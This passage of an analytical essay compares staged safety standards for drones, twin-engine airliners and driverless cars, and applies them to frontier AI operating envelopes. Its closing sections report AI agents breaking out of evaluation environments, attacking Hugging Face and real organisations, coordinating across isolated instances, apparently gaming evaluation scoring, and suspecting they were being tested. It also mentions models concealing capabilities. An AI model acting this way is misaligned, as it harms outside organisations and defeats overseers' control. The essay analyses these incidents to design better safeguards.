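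All three encounter models also depend on past traffic. The terminal model uses records of aircraft with transponders or ADS-B, but the team also used it to test how well ground sensors alone protect a drone from aircraft that have neither. That test assumes both groups fly the same way. Every encounter has only two aircraft, so none of the runs show whether avoiding one aircraft puts the drone in the path of another.

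Revising an encounter model may greatly change the ratios. The delay tests used the second version of the terminal model, which covered only airports with a single runway. The final runs used the third version, which added airports with several runways and changed how the program places the aircraft. With a 5-second delay, the medium drone's ratio was 0.20 in the delay tests and 0.10 in the final runs with ADS-B, a transponder sensor and ground sensors. The sensors and tracking software had also changed, so the encounter model may not account for all the difference. Still, the gap is larger than most differences between equipment classes.

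Outsiders couldn't easily check the effect of these choices because the team used the second version of the laboratory's simulator, and only the first version was public in May 2022.

### Fixed test vectors

Engineers can also test a system on a fixed list of encounters, known as test vectors. Each one specifies the paths and the correct response, so two laboratories that test the same equipment should get the same result.

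RTCA's vectors for Phase One included mid-air collisions between January 2000 and June 2010, 95 difficult cases that a research panel had used to define "well clear", and encounters from a NASA flight test. In *The Effects of Severity of Losses of Well Clear*, Ghatas, Tsakpinis and colleagues ran these vectors through a simulation of a complete Phase One system. They tested each sensor separately. They also ran every encounter with perfect position data to separate the sensor's errors from other problems.

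With ADS-B, the drone stayed well clear in 96 percent of head-on runs and 99 percent of runs with converging aircraft, but in only 12 percent of runs using the vectors designed to test manoeuvring aircraft. Perfect data raised the last figure to 13 percent, so sensor errors were not the main cause of the failures. A correction that surrounds the other aircraft with imaginary ones, to allow for uncertainty about its position, raised it to 32 percent, probably because the imaginary aircraft made the drone turn earlier.

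Ghatas and colleagues concluded that the study had revealed no surprising or serious problems. They measured how deeply each aircraft entered the well-clear volume on a scale from 0 percent (no entry) to 100 percent (a collision), and fewer than 1.5 percent of all encounters scored above 50. But the evidence for radar was limited, because they had left out vectors in which the other aircraft was outside a sensor's coverage or that were designed to cause a loss of well clear. Only 18 vectors remained for radar, including two with manoeuvring aircraft and none at high speed. Even if those 18 had been a random sample and the system had passed them all, the 95 percent upper limit on its failure rate would have been about 15 percent.

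In *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Detect and Avoid System*, a companion study, Ghatas, Jack and colleagues used 180 encounters from Lincoln Laboratory's models. The study shows how the standard scores alerts. The system must alert if the other aircraft enters a defined hazard zone, and must not alert if the aircraft stays outside a larger zone. Either response is acceptable if the aircraft enters the larger zone but not the hazard zone. A warning is late if it comes less than 15 seconds before the aircraft enters the hazard zone, and early if it comes more than 75 seconds before.

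In correlated encounters with radar, the system missed the corrective alert, the level below a warning, in 54 percent of runs. The correction for uncertainty reduced that to 39 percent, and perfect data reduced it to 13 percent. Sensor errors caused most of the missed alerts, unlike in the manoeuvring vectors.

### Checking the simulator with flight tests

Both kinds of simulation depend on models of the equipment and the pilot, which engineers can check in flight. For smaller drones, ASTM International's *Standard Guide for Testing Detect and Avoid Systems for Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2025) calls for the manufacturer to first validate its models of the system's parts with flight tests. Once the models match the flights, the manufacturer can run enough simulations to calculate the risk ratio and the loss-of-well-clear ratio. The guide also calls for the manufacturer to report its work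 in a standard form, so that a regulator can follow it.

For example, engineers could fly a drone past another aircraft, record both paths, and feed them into the simulator. If the real radar detected the aircraft at 3 nautical miles and the simulated one at 4, the radar model needs correcting before anyone can rely on the risk ratios. Checking the simulator this way takes far fewer flights than measuring the risk ratio directly, because every pass gives a detection range and an alert time, even if the aircraft stay safely apart.

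Some of these quantities still take many measurements to estimate. The simulated pilot's delay near an airport has a mean of 5 seconds and a standard deviation of about 3.6 seconds. To estimate a real mean delay to within a second at 95 percent confidence, testers would have to time about 50 responses. That precision would be worthwhile if an extra second of pilot delay adds as much risk as an extra second of equipment delay.

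Flight tests are much weaker evidence about the encounter model because the test crew chooses where the other aircraft will fly. A hundred successful passes don't show how often real traffic approaches from that direction. Checking the encounter model requires new traffic records that the researchers didn't use to build it. ASTM International's guide excludes monitoring after the system enters service.

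### Published and hidden test sets

RTCA planned to publish its test vectors with the Phase One standard. Publishing them lets manufacturers find mistakes early and anyone repeat the test. Passing shows that the equipment handles those encounters and that the manufacturer has interpreted the alerting rules correctly in them. It doesn't give a failure rate for other encounters, because the manufacturer can adjust the equipment until it passes. The designers also chose many of the vectors because they were difficult, so even a score achieved without such adjustment doesn't show how the system would perform in ordinary traffic.

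A hidden set can support a claim about encounters the manufacturer hasn't seen if the tester draws the set at random from a stated encounter model. If a system passes 300 such encounters without a failure, the tester can say with 95 percent confidence that it fails in fewer than 1 percent of encounters from that model. The claim still depends on the model, so if the model contains no aircraft without transponders, the hidden set won't test the system against them. Unlike some AI models, a DAA system can't behave better because it recognises a test.

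Repeated attempts also make a pass weaker evidence, even when the test set is secret. A system that fails in exactly 1 percent of encounters has about a 5 percent chance of passing a set of 300. If its manufacturer submits ten versions with that same failure rate, and each gets a new random set, the chance that at least one passes is about 40 percent. Reusing the same set saves the tester work, but each result gives the manufacturer information about its contents. A tester therefore needs to limit the number of attempts and report all of them, including the failures.

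## Moving to the next phase on evidence from use

A hidden test set can show how a system handles encounters drawn from a stated model, but the model may leave out something that happens in service. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) describes the resulting problem for driverless cars. Only large-scale use can remove the remaining uncertainty about a car's safety, but that uncertainty makes such use hard to justify. A staged standard can address this by allowing limited use first and stating what service record would justify wider use. Aviation regulators have taken this approach to twin-engine airliners since the 1980s.

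### Diversion times for twin-engine airliners

If one engine on a twin-engine airliner stops, the crew uses the other to reach a suitable airport. Under American rules, these aircraft used to have to stay within 60 minutes of such an airport at single-engine speed, which ruled out many direct ocean routes. In 1985, according to FAA (2003), the agency began to let airlines fly certain twins farther out under a programme, called ETOPS, that it closely controlled and monitored. The name originally stood for extended-range operation with two-engine airplanes.

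The permitted time grew in steps. FAA's *Airworthiness standards* summarises the earlier guidance, under which an aircraft type normally qualified for 120 minutes after its engines had run for 250,000 hours in service worldwide. It qualified for 180 minutes after at least a year of reliable operation at 120. The FAA wrote the programme into regulation with *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007). FAA's *Appendix K* now contains the thresholds, which limit the average rate of in-flight engine shutdowns over 12 months across the world fleet of one combination of aircraft and engine.

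| Diversion time | Highest shutdown rate per 1,000 engine-hours | Same rate in hours |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05, with a plan to reach 0.02 | One in 20,000 |
| Up to 180 minutes | 0.02 | One in 50,000 |
| Beyond 180 minutes | 0.01 | One in 100,000 |

The limits are less rigid than they appear in the table. A manufacturer can get approval for 120 minutes at a rate of 0.05 if it lists corrective actions that would bring the rate down to 0.02. A manufacturer that misses one of the stricter limits can also add corrective actions, if it has shown that they would achieve the required rate. Approval can therefore depend partly on a forecast of how well corrective actions will work. The FAA may also accept a different rate. Its reporting rules apply the 0.02 limit to some aircraft with approval for 207 minutes in the North Pacific.

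The shutdown of a single engine is a proxy for losing both, and it happens often enough to count. At a rate of 0.02 per 1,000 engine-hours, a fleet would have about five shutdowns in 250,000 engine-hours. That is too few to estimate the rate precisely. If a fleet has exactly five, the 95 percent upper limit on its true rate is about 0.042. Even with no shutdowns in that time, the upper limit would be 0.012, which is slightly too high for diversions beyond 180 minutes.

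### The chance of losing both engines

Suppose each engine shuts down λ times per hour on average, the flight lasts T hours, and the diversion takes d hours. Either engine may stop first, and the other must then keep running until the aircraft lands. If the two failures are independent,

P(losing both engines) ≈ (2 × T × λ) × (d × λ)

At 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, λ is 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. On an eight-hour flight, the chance of a first shutdown is 2 × 8 × 2 × 10⁻⁵, or 3.2 in 10,000. The chance that the other engine stops during a three-hour diversion is 6 in 100,000. Multiplying these gives the chance of losing both engines, which is about 1.9 in 100 million for the flight, or 2.4 in a billion per hour of flying.

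Dividing by the length of the flight leaves 2λ²d, so the risk per hour depends only on the shutdown rate and the diversion time.

| Shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Diversion | Chance of losing both engines, per billion flight hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 hours | 10 |
| 0.02 | 2 hours | 1.6 |
| 0.02 | 3 hours | 2.4 |
| 0.01 | 3 hours | 0.6 |
| 0.01 | 5 hours | 1.0 |

Halving the shutdown rate cuts the calculated risk to a quarter, so it would allow a diversion four times as long at the same risk. A modest improvement in engines could therefore allow flights over much more ocean. By the 3/p rule, demonstrating a risk of 2.4 in a billion directly would take 1.25 billion flight hours without a double failure. Counting shutdowns requires at least 250,000 engine-hours, or 125,000 flight hours on a twin.

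The formula overstates the risk by assuming that every first shutdown happens at the farthest point from an airport. But it may understate the risk because the remaining engine has to work harder during the diversion. Its most important assumption is that the two engine shutdowns are independent.

### Eastern Air Lines Flight 855

On 5 May 1983, a three-engine Lockheed L-1011 left Miami for Nassau with 172 people on board. Mechanics had replaced a detector in the oil system of each engine and fitted all three detectors without the rubber seals that keep the oil in. One engine lost oil pressure, so the crew shut it down and turned back. The other two then stopped. The aircraft glided from about 13,000 feet to about 4,000 feet before the crew restarted the first engine and landed safely.

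At 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, the chance of three independent shutdowns in the same hour is 8 in a million billion. With engines ten times less reliable, the chance would still be only 8 in a trillion. The calculation did not apply to Flight 855 because one mistake affected every engine, known as a common-cause failure.

Such causes can be rare and still account for most of the risk. Suppose that, on the eight-hour flight above, one shutdown in 1,000 has a cause that also stops the other engine. This adds 3.2 in 10 million to the risk, about 17 times the risk from independent failures. Independent failures would be the larger risk only if shared causes accounted for fewer than about one shutdown in 17,000, and a fleet's record of five shutdowns is too small to establish that.

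Regulators therefore have to prevent shared causes of failure through design and maintenance rules. American ETOPS maintenance rules now restrict work on both engines during the same visit, unless different mechanics do it or a second qualified person supervises. FAA design rules require three independent sources of electrical power. They also require a warning when there is too little fuel to reach the destination, since running out of fuel stops every engine. A low shutdown rate can't substitute for meeting these requirements.

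### What safe operation adds to prior confidence

Strigini (2025) gives a simple example of why service experience is valuable even after a careful safety analysis. Engineers calculate that the risk of an accident is one in 10 million per mission. There is a 10 percent chance that they are wrong and the risk is really one in 100. The overall risk is then

0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³

Nearly all of this risk comes from doubt about the analysis. Safe missions reduce that doubt, because a system with a one-in-100 risk would probably have had an accident before long. After 300 safe missions, the overall risk is about one in 18,000 by Bayes' rule.

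This example gives exact probabilities to two possibilities, but a real assessor rarely has grounds for such a complete prior. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial prior. In the version in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), the assessor states a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε. This confidence might come from simulation, checks on the car's emergency braking, or how often similar systems turned out to be safe. The assessor's only other assumption about the failure rate is a lower limit that no real vehicle could go below.

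Infinitely many priors fit that statement. The method finds the one that leaves the least confidence, after the test, that the failure rate is below the required limit p. When there have been no failures, this prior puts all its weight on two rates. It puts θ on ε, the worst rate that still meets the goal. It puts the rest just above p, where the system is unacceptable but hardest to catch. After n miles without a failure, the confidence is at least

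θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Every other prior that fits the assessor's statement gives at least this much confidence, so the assessor doesn't have to defend a choice among them.

The saving can be large. RAND's 275 million miles without a death become 69 million if the assessor starts with 90 percent confidence that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers. The odds that the cars are acceptable are then 9 to 1 before the test, and they need to reach 19 to 1 for 95 percent confidence. If the assessor starts with 80 percent confidence, the same formula gives about 144 million miles, and with 50 percent it gives about 273 million, almost the same as RAND's figure. (The Bayesian figure is the probability that this system is good, which RAND's confidence level is not.)

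The result is a worst case only if the assessor's statement is sound and the trials are independent. An assessor who claims 90 percent confidence when the evidence supports 60 will get an overly optimistic answer. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) allows for doubt about independence, and finds that a long run without failures can eventually reduce conservative confidence in a limit on the failure rate. This is probably because such a run makes it easier to believe that the tests were repeating one another. The reduction doesn't happen if the software has some chance of containing no faults.

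### Using past operation to justify more

*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) turns this reasoning into a method for expanding a fleet. The method calculates how much longer the fleet can run before the chance of a mishap exceeds an acceptable level. The assessor only has to state the probability that the system has no dangerous design fault.

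Suppose the system is 90 percent likely to have no fault that could cause a mishap, it has completed 1,000 trips safely, and the operator wants to run 5,000 more. A fault that causes a mishap every ten trips would already have appeared, and one that causes a mishap every million trips would probably stay hidden. The worst case is a fault between these two that causes about one mishap in 2,700 trips. It has a 69 percent chance of staying hidden for the first 1,000 trips and an 84 percent chance of causing at least one mishap in the next 5,000. The 1,000 safe trips reduce the probability that this fault exists from 10 to about 7 percent, so the chance of a mishap in the next 5,000 trips is at most about 6 percent.

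Bishop and colleagues calculate how much prior confidence would support different extensions. The last column is for a fleet that grows by the same number of vehicles every month, so it completes a given amount of driving in less and less time.

| Future operation, as a multiple of past operation | Prior confidence needed for a 95% chance of no mishap | Calendar time covered after one year, growing fleet |
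|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% | 0.1 years |
| 1 | 82% | 0.4 years |
| 5 | 92% | 1.45 years |
| 100 | 95% | 9 years |

An assessor with only 50 percent prior confidence that the system has no fault can still justify running it for another fifth of the time it has already run. Running it 100 times as long requires prior confidence close to the final 95 percent. With 92 percent prior confidence, the chance that a mishap ever happens is at most 8 percent, however many times the operator extends the run.

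An operator can also use the method to decide how fast to expand. In one example, an operator runs five vehicles for two years, then adds ten a month. The period for which the operator has 95 percent confidence drops to ten months when the expansion begins. If the operator adds only three a month for the first year, the period never falls below about 15 months, which leaves more time to notice a problem.

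The guarantee holds only if the vehicle and the way people use it do not change. A single mishap proves there was a fault, so it reduces the confidence calculated this way to zero. It is also hard to claim a substantial chance that a complex machine-learning system has no faults. Bishop and colleagues therefore think the method could cover the whole life of simple vehicles in mines or factories, but only the early operation of cars on public roads. Those cars may have a very low failure rate, and treating it as zero works only while the expected number of mishaps stays far below one.

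### What driverless-car records can now show

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, has collected the longest public record for testing these ideas, and more outcomes have become measurable as its mileage has grown. At 7.1 million driverless miles, Waymo's researchers could report an 80 percent lower rate of injury crashes than for human drivers, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). Their latest peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* reports that it found an 85 percent reduction in suspected serious injuries.

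Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. The approximate counts below are calculated from its published differences and percentages.

| Crashes with | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

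Waymo does not yet test deaths as a separate outcome, saying it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result. At RAND's national rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over this distance. Even with no deaths, the 95 percent upper limit on Waymo's rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, about the same as the human rate. The comparison would also need a local human rate, because Waymo's figures cover city streets but not motorways.

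An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, supports the general result. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and reports 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police, and 81 percent fewer with injuries. The overall reduction was 76 percent in Phoenix but 35 percent in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4 percent higher than for people. A regulator deciding whether to allow expansion in one city would need that city's figures as well as the total.

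Waymo's record also combines many software versions, because each version has too few miles to assess on its own. The record therefore shows that the company's service has been safer than human driving on these measures, but it is much weaker evidence about the latest version. Waymo uses its safety case to decide whether a release is safe enough before deploying it, and later uses the crash record to check that process.

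### Rules for advancing and stepping back

A standard needs to state the *minimum exposure*, which is how much use a system must complete, and in which conditions, before the next phase. The old ETOPS guidance, for example, required a year of flying routes up to 120 minutes from a diversion airport before an airline could extend to 180. A million miles in easy conditions may provide little evidence about harder ones. Waymo's city miles would be weak evidence that its cars are ready for motorways.

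Some evidence does carry over when conditions change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a car that has driven safely in winter and will now drive in summer. If the assessor is 90 percent confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replace only about 120 summer ones. A new phase usually brings harder conditions, where an assessor couldn't make that assumption.

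Exposure can also come after approval if engineering evidence is strong enough. ETOPS has an "Early" route that relies on design analysis, ground tests and demonstration flights, much as UN Regulation 157 relied on engineering evidence for higher speeds. A combined route requires at least 15,000 engine-hours in service. Even with no shutdowns, that would show only that the rate was below 0.2 per 1,000 hours, ten times the limit for 180 minutes. FAA rules therefore require manufacturers that use the Early method to track and resolve problems during the first 250,000 engine-hours of service. For twins, they must continue doing so until the shutdown rate is within its limit and the FAA considers it stable.

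*Incident reporting* has to cover warning signs as well as accidents. The ETOPS list includes engine shutdowns, loss of thrust control, fuel leaks, diversions caused by problems with important systems, and backup power failures, even when the backup wasn't needed. Manufacturers normally report every month and include the hours flown. Driverless-car companies in the United States must report crashes but not mileage. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but IIHS couldn't calculate crash rates for the other companies. IIHS's president says the present system isn't good enough to continuously monitor a large-scale expansion.

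The standard must also define when an updated system still counts as the same system. Under the Early ETOPS rules, the FAA may let a manufacturer that changes an approved aircraft track problems only in the changed systems, provided the change doesn't require a new type certificate for the aircraft or its engine. For a new engine type, the manufacturer must track every problem with the new engine installation. Retraining a driving model rarely leaves a clear boundary between changed and unchanged parts, and Zhao and colleagues treat thorough retraining as a change that may alter the failure rate.

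A regulator could still let a new version keep its permissions while it builds its own record. In Waymo's comparison, human drivers have about 0.21 crashes involving serious injury or death per million miles. By the 3/p rule, a new version would need to drive about 14 million miles without such a crash to show that it was no worse than human drivers. A company that drives millions of miles a week could do that in weeks, if it did not change the software during that time.

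The standard should set the conditions for returning to an earlier phase before the new phase opens, when nobody yet has a fleet to protect. Under ETOPS, manufacturers must tell operators how to keep the engine shutdown rate within its limit, but the FAA's reporting rule sets no rate at which the permitted diversion time automatically falls.

A regulator setting a numerical trigger has to balance false alarms against missed problems. Suppose a new version of Waymo's software drives 10 million miles. At the company's present rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, it should have about seven. If the regulator orders a return to the previous phase at 12 crashes, a version as safe as the present one has a 4 percent chance of triggering the return by chance. A version with twice the crash rate has a 69 percent chance. Waiting for 20 million miles and setting the trigger at 21 crashes would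 raise that to 89 percent and lower the chance of a false alarm to 3 percent. But it would also expose the public to the worse version for twice as long.

For rarer and more serious harms, a standard can't require a measured failure rate before restricting a system's use. If a target allows one serious accident in 100 million kilometres, a system that meets it has only about a one-in-1,000 chance of a serious accident in its first 100,000 kilometres. One early accident is therefore enough reason to return to narrower conditions while investigators find out whether it was bad luck or the system is less safe than its developer believed.

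## Defining phases and operating envelopes for frontier AI

Applying rules for moving between phases requires knowing which phase a system is in. This is fairly easy for a drone, because its altitude, airspace and sensors are on record. A language model is harder to place, because it may answer a pupil's history question and, a second later, edit a bank's payment software for another user. An operating envelope for frontier AI therefore has to describe the model's deployment as well as the model itself.

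### Five conditions that could define an envelope

| Condition | Narrow setting | Wide setting |
|---|---|---|
| Who has access | 20 named employees | Anyone with an email address |
| Tools and permissions | Reads files in one folder | Changes live systems, sends email and spends money |
| Time without review | A person approves each action | The system works for a week before anyone looks |
| Reversibility | Staff can restore every change from a copy | Payments and messages leave the company at once |
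| Safeguards | Filters on requests and answers, and a monitor that can stop the system | None |

Restricting *access* can make up for weaker safeguards. In a 2024 plan that Anthropic (2026) still publishes alongside its safety policy, the company proposed adjusting its filters for partners after checking how trustworthy they were and how beneficial their work was. An outside auditor could ask to see the approval for each account in a random sample. It is harder to check who is using an account, because a vetted company can share its login.

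*Permissions* are probably the easiest condition to check. Software enforces them, so an auditor can write a program that attempts each forbidden action and see whether each attempt fails. But an agent can sometimes do more than its permissions suggest. If an agent may only approve code changes, but another program automatically installs whatever it approves, the agent can in effect change the live system. The auditor therefore also has to trace what happens to the agent's output.

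*Time without review* matters because agents work fast. An agent that acts every ten seconds takes 8,640 actions a day. If the agent can't alter the log, time stamps show how often someone reviewed its work, but not whether the reviewer paid attention. A person who approves 500 requests a day may stop reading them, much as pilots start to ignore frequent alerts. To test this, the auditor could insert harmless actions that break the rules and count how many the reviewer stops.

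An auditor can check *reversibility* by asking the operator to undo a day's work as a drill. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) treats reversible and irreversible threats separately. Nobody can undo the leak of a secret, but whether other mistakes are reversible depends partly on how soon somebody notices them. If a company keeps backups for 30 days and discovers an agent's mistake on day 40, it can no longer restore the data.

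*Safeguards* are the closest equivalent to a DAA system's equipment class. An outsider with an ordinary account can test the filters on a public model. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a more ambitious test, which compared the company's automated search for ways round its biological weapons filters with the work of outsiders it pays for finding them. Anthropic judged the comparison itself and concluded that it had met its goal of at least matching the outsiders.

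Outsiders find it harder to check monitoring inside a company, but they have reason to check it, because monitoring is expensive and a company could save money by covering less activity. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 percent in computing overhead, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. A standard would need to state what share of activity the monitor must cover.

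### How developers stage their duties

Developers' safety frameworks mostly use capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which the company began rewriting in August 2026, has "High" and "Critical" levels. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, has four thresholds. One covers systems that could significantly help people with basic technical training produce catastrophic chemical or biological weapons, and another covers systems that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new ones. The other two cover sabotage by AI systems in high-stakes settings and the automation of research. For each threshold, the policy sets out Anthropic's own plan and a more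 demanding recommendation for the whole industry.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to reduce its models' risks to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It argued that if careful developers paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". GovAI is more favourable in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep, but notes that the new reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself.

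It can also be hard to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. Models cross the research threshold if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI could plausibly be a substantial cause of a doubling in the rate of progress. In the policy's example, a normal year brings a 9-fold increase in computing and efficiency combined, so two years' progress in one would be an 81-fold increase.

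METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's assessment of this threshold with access to a private version of the August risk report. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, says METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. In the policy's example, that would be about a 76-fold increase instead of an 81-fold one, a difference that nobody is likely to measure reliably. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

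On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner reports that Anthropic based this on what it expects from future models, and that a day earlier it had said its newest model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other the company's rate of progress. But Anthropic both forecasts when the extra duties begin and has to carry them out. METR could examine the evidence, but readers mostly can't. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers.

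*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted partly from aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk it would tolerate. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as important as pausing development, so an outsider couldn't tell whether the company had kept its commitments. Anthropic has rewritten its framework since then, but in version 3.4 the company still says it can't specify in much detail which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

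### What a capability threshold leaves out

Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues object in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) that capability thresholds are used as proxies for risk without stating how likely or severe the harm is. British nuclear regulation, by contrast, treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable. A capability threshold mainly shows that some harm is possible. It often leaves out context, such as how many people are trying to cause that harm, so it is hard to say how strong the safeguards need to be.

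Suppose a model prepares payments to suppliers and gets one in 10,000 badly wrong. At 1,000 payments a day, with a clerk who catches nine errors in ten, a bad payment leaves the company about once every 100 days. Without the clerk, it happens about once every ten days, even though the model's capability is the same.

Testers can measure a model's capability before any harm happens, as a good proxy requires, but capability doesn't fall when somebody makes the system safer. Adding a clerk or removing internet access reduces the risk without changing the model's test score. The score can also fall without any gain in safety if a model conceals what it can do, a possibility Stelling and colleagues mention.

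Developers have a reasonable case for using these thresholds anyway. Before release, they cannot calculate the likelihood of harm, because there are no records of use and nobody knows how many users will attempt something harmful. They can still test whether the model is able to help such users. Nor can developers safely wait for a record of accidents. Stelling and colleagues point out that older industries learned much of their safety practice from accidents, whereas some harms from AI could be irreversible or global.

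A capability threshold can show when the existing evidence for a system's safety no longer holds, and an operating envelope then defines where the system may operate given new evidence. For example, a safety case for a weak model may rest on the argument that the model couldn't do serious damage even if it tried. That argument fails once the model crosses the relevant threshold, and the developer must then rely on permissions, monitoring and evidence about the model's behaviour.

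Anthropic's policy already combines capabilities and operating conditions in one threshold. Its sabotage threshold applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity to act alone and covertly. A company could move a system below that threshold by removing some of its access, without retraining the model. According to Ziosi and colleagues, most frameworks emphasize such conditions less than capabilities.

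### Staged access to the same model

Developers have also started to release their most capable models in stages. About 150 organisations received a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model from April 2026, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026). In June, Anthropic released the model's successor as two products, which its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes as the same underlying model. Fable 5 was available to everyone and passed some risky questions to a less capable model. Mythos 5 had some safeguards lifted and went to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Versions 5.1 and 5.2 kept this division.

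*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes three ways to use the version Anthropic released in November.

| Product | Who can use it | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | Anyone | General work, with blocks on high-risk cybersecurity tasks and most biology research |
| Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security | Business customers with an Enterprise plan | Scanning code for weaknesses and tracking repairs |
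| Mythos 5.2 | Organisations that Anthropic has verified for cybersecurity or life sciences | Beneficial work in those fields that Fable would block |

These are three envelopes for one model. The Claude Security product is the most interesting for a standard, because customers can use it without passing the cybersecurity check. The tool's narrow scope replaces some of the vetting, much as an aircraft whose DAA system uses ground sensors can fly without onboard radar if it stays within the sensors' range.

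OpenAI made a similar division in September. It classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity and limited the full cyber functions to a small group of testers, as Axios reported that month.

These releases widen access step by step, but the model changes as well. Under ETOPS, regulators could use the record of an aircraft-engine combination to justify longer flights by that same combination. Organisations that tried the Mythos preview in April learned about a model several versions older than the one on sale in November. Their experience may show that the vetting works, but it is weaker evidence about the new model.

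Safeguards also change between versions. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 percent fewer requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as before. The drop alone doesn't show this, because blocks would also fall if the filter had become more lenient. A standard would require the developer to run the same harmful and harmless requests through both versions and report how many harmful requests each allowed and how many harmless ones it blocked.

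Staged operating envelopes have to start before release, because employees use new models first and often give them more access than customers can. Anthropic's policy gives the example of a model that could interfere with the training of its successors. In its August report, Anthropic argues that use outside the company is less likely to cause catastrophic harm than use inside it.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out three stages. In the research stage, the model runs in closed test environments without live internet access. Employees then use it for practical work, and finally people and organisations outside the company can use it. The model must pass a safety review before each new stage. OpenAI says it has held back GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its safety standards. This process is close to a staged standard, but OpenAI conducts the reviews itself,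 and its own advisory group and a board committee oversee them.

### Testing whether the boundary holds

All these stages assume that the system stays within the environment its operator assigns it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to METR's August report, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, which seemed aimed mainly at learning how the evaluation scored results.

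The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. The incidents in AISI's tests differed because the agents were allowed to use the internet and broke rules of conduct rather than a technical barrier.

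The boundary of an operating envelope can fail like any other piece of equipment, so it needs its own requirement and test. Under detect-and-avoid (DAA) standards, engineers test a radar's range and accuracy separately, even though the simulated risk ratio assumes that the radar works.

OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face incident that it should not rely on closed test environments alone. It now monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools, and has teams of its strongest models look for ways out of the training environment. These searches test how secure the environment is, but they don't establish whether a model would go through a gap if it found one.

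Anthropic measured this in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened test environment. Models could solve most of the scenarios only by leaving the environment. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used files or credentials outside the environment in 39 percent of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 percent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent. The scenarios gave the models an unusually strong reason to leave, so the rate in ordinary work should be lower. But Mythos 5.2 more often expressed suspicion that it was being tested than earlier models did, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

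Even a low rate may not be enough when many agents run at once. If 100 agents independently encounter the same gap and each has a 3.1 percent chance of using it, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.969¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.96

Agents that exchange messages aren't independent, because one that finds a gap in a barrier can tell the others. The barrier therefore has to work even if each agent's failure rate is low.

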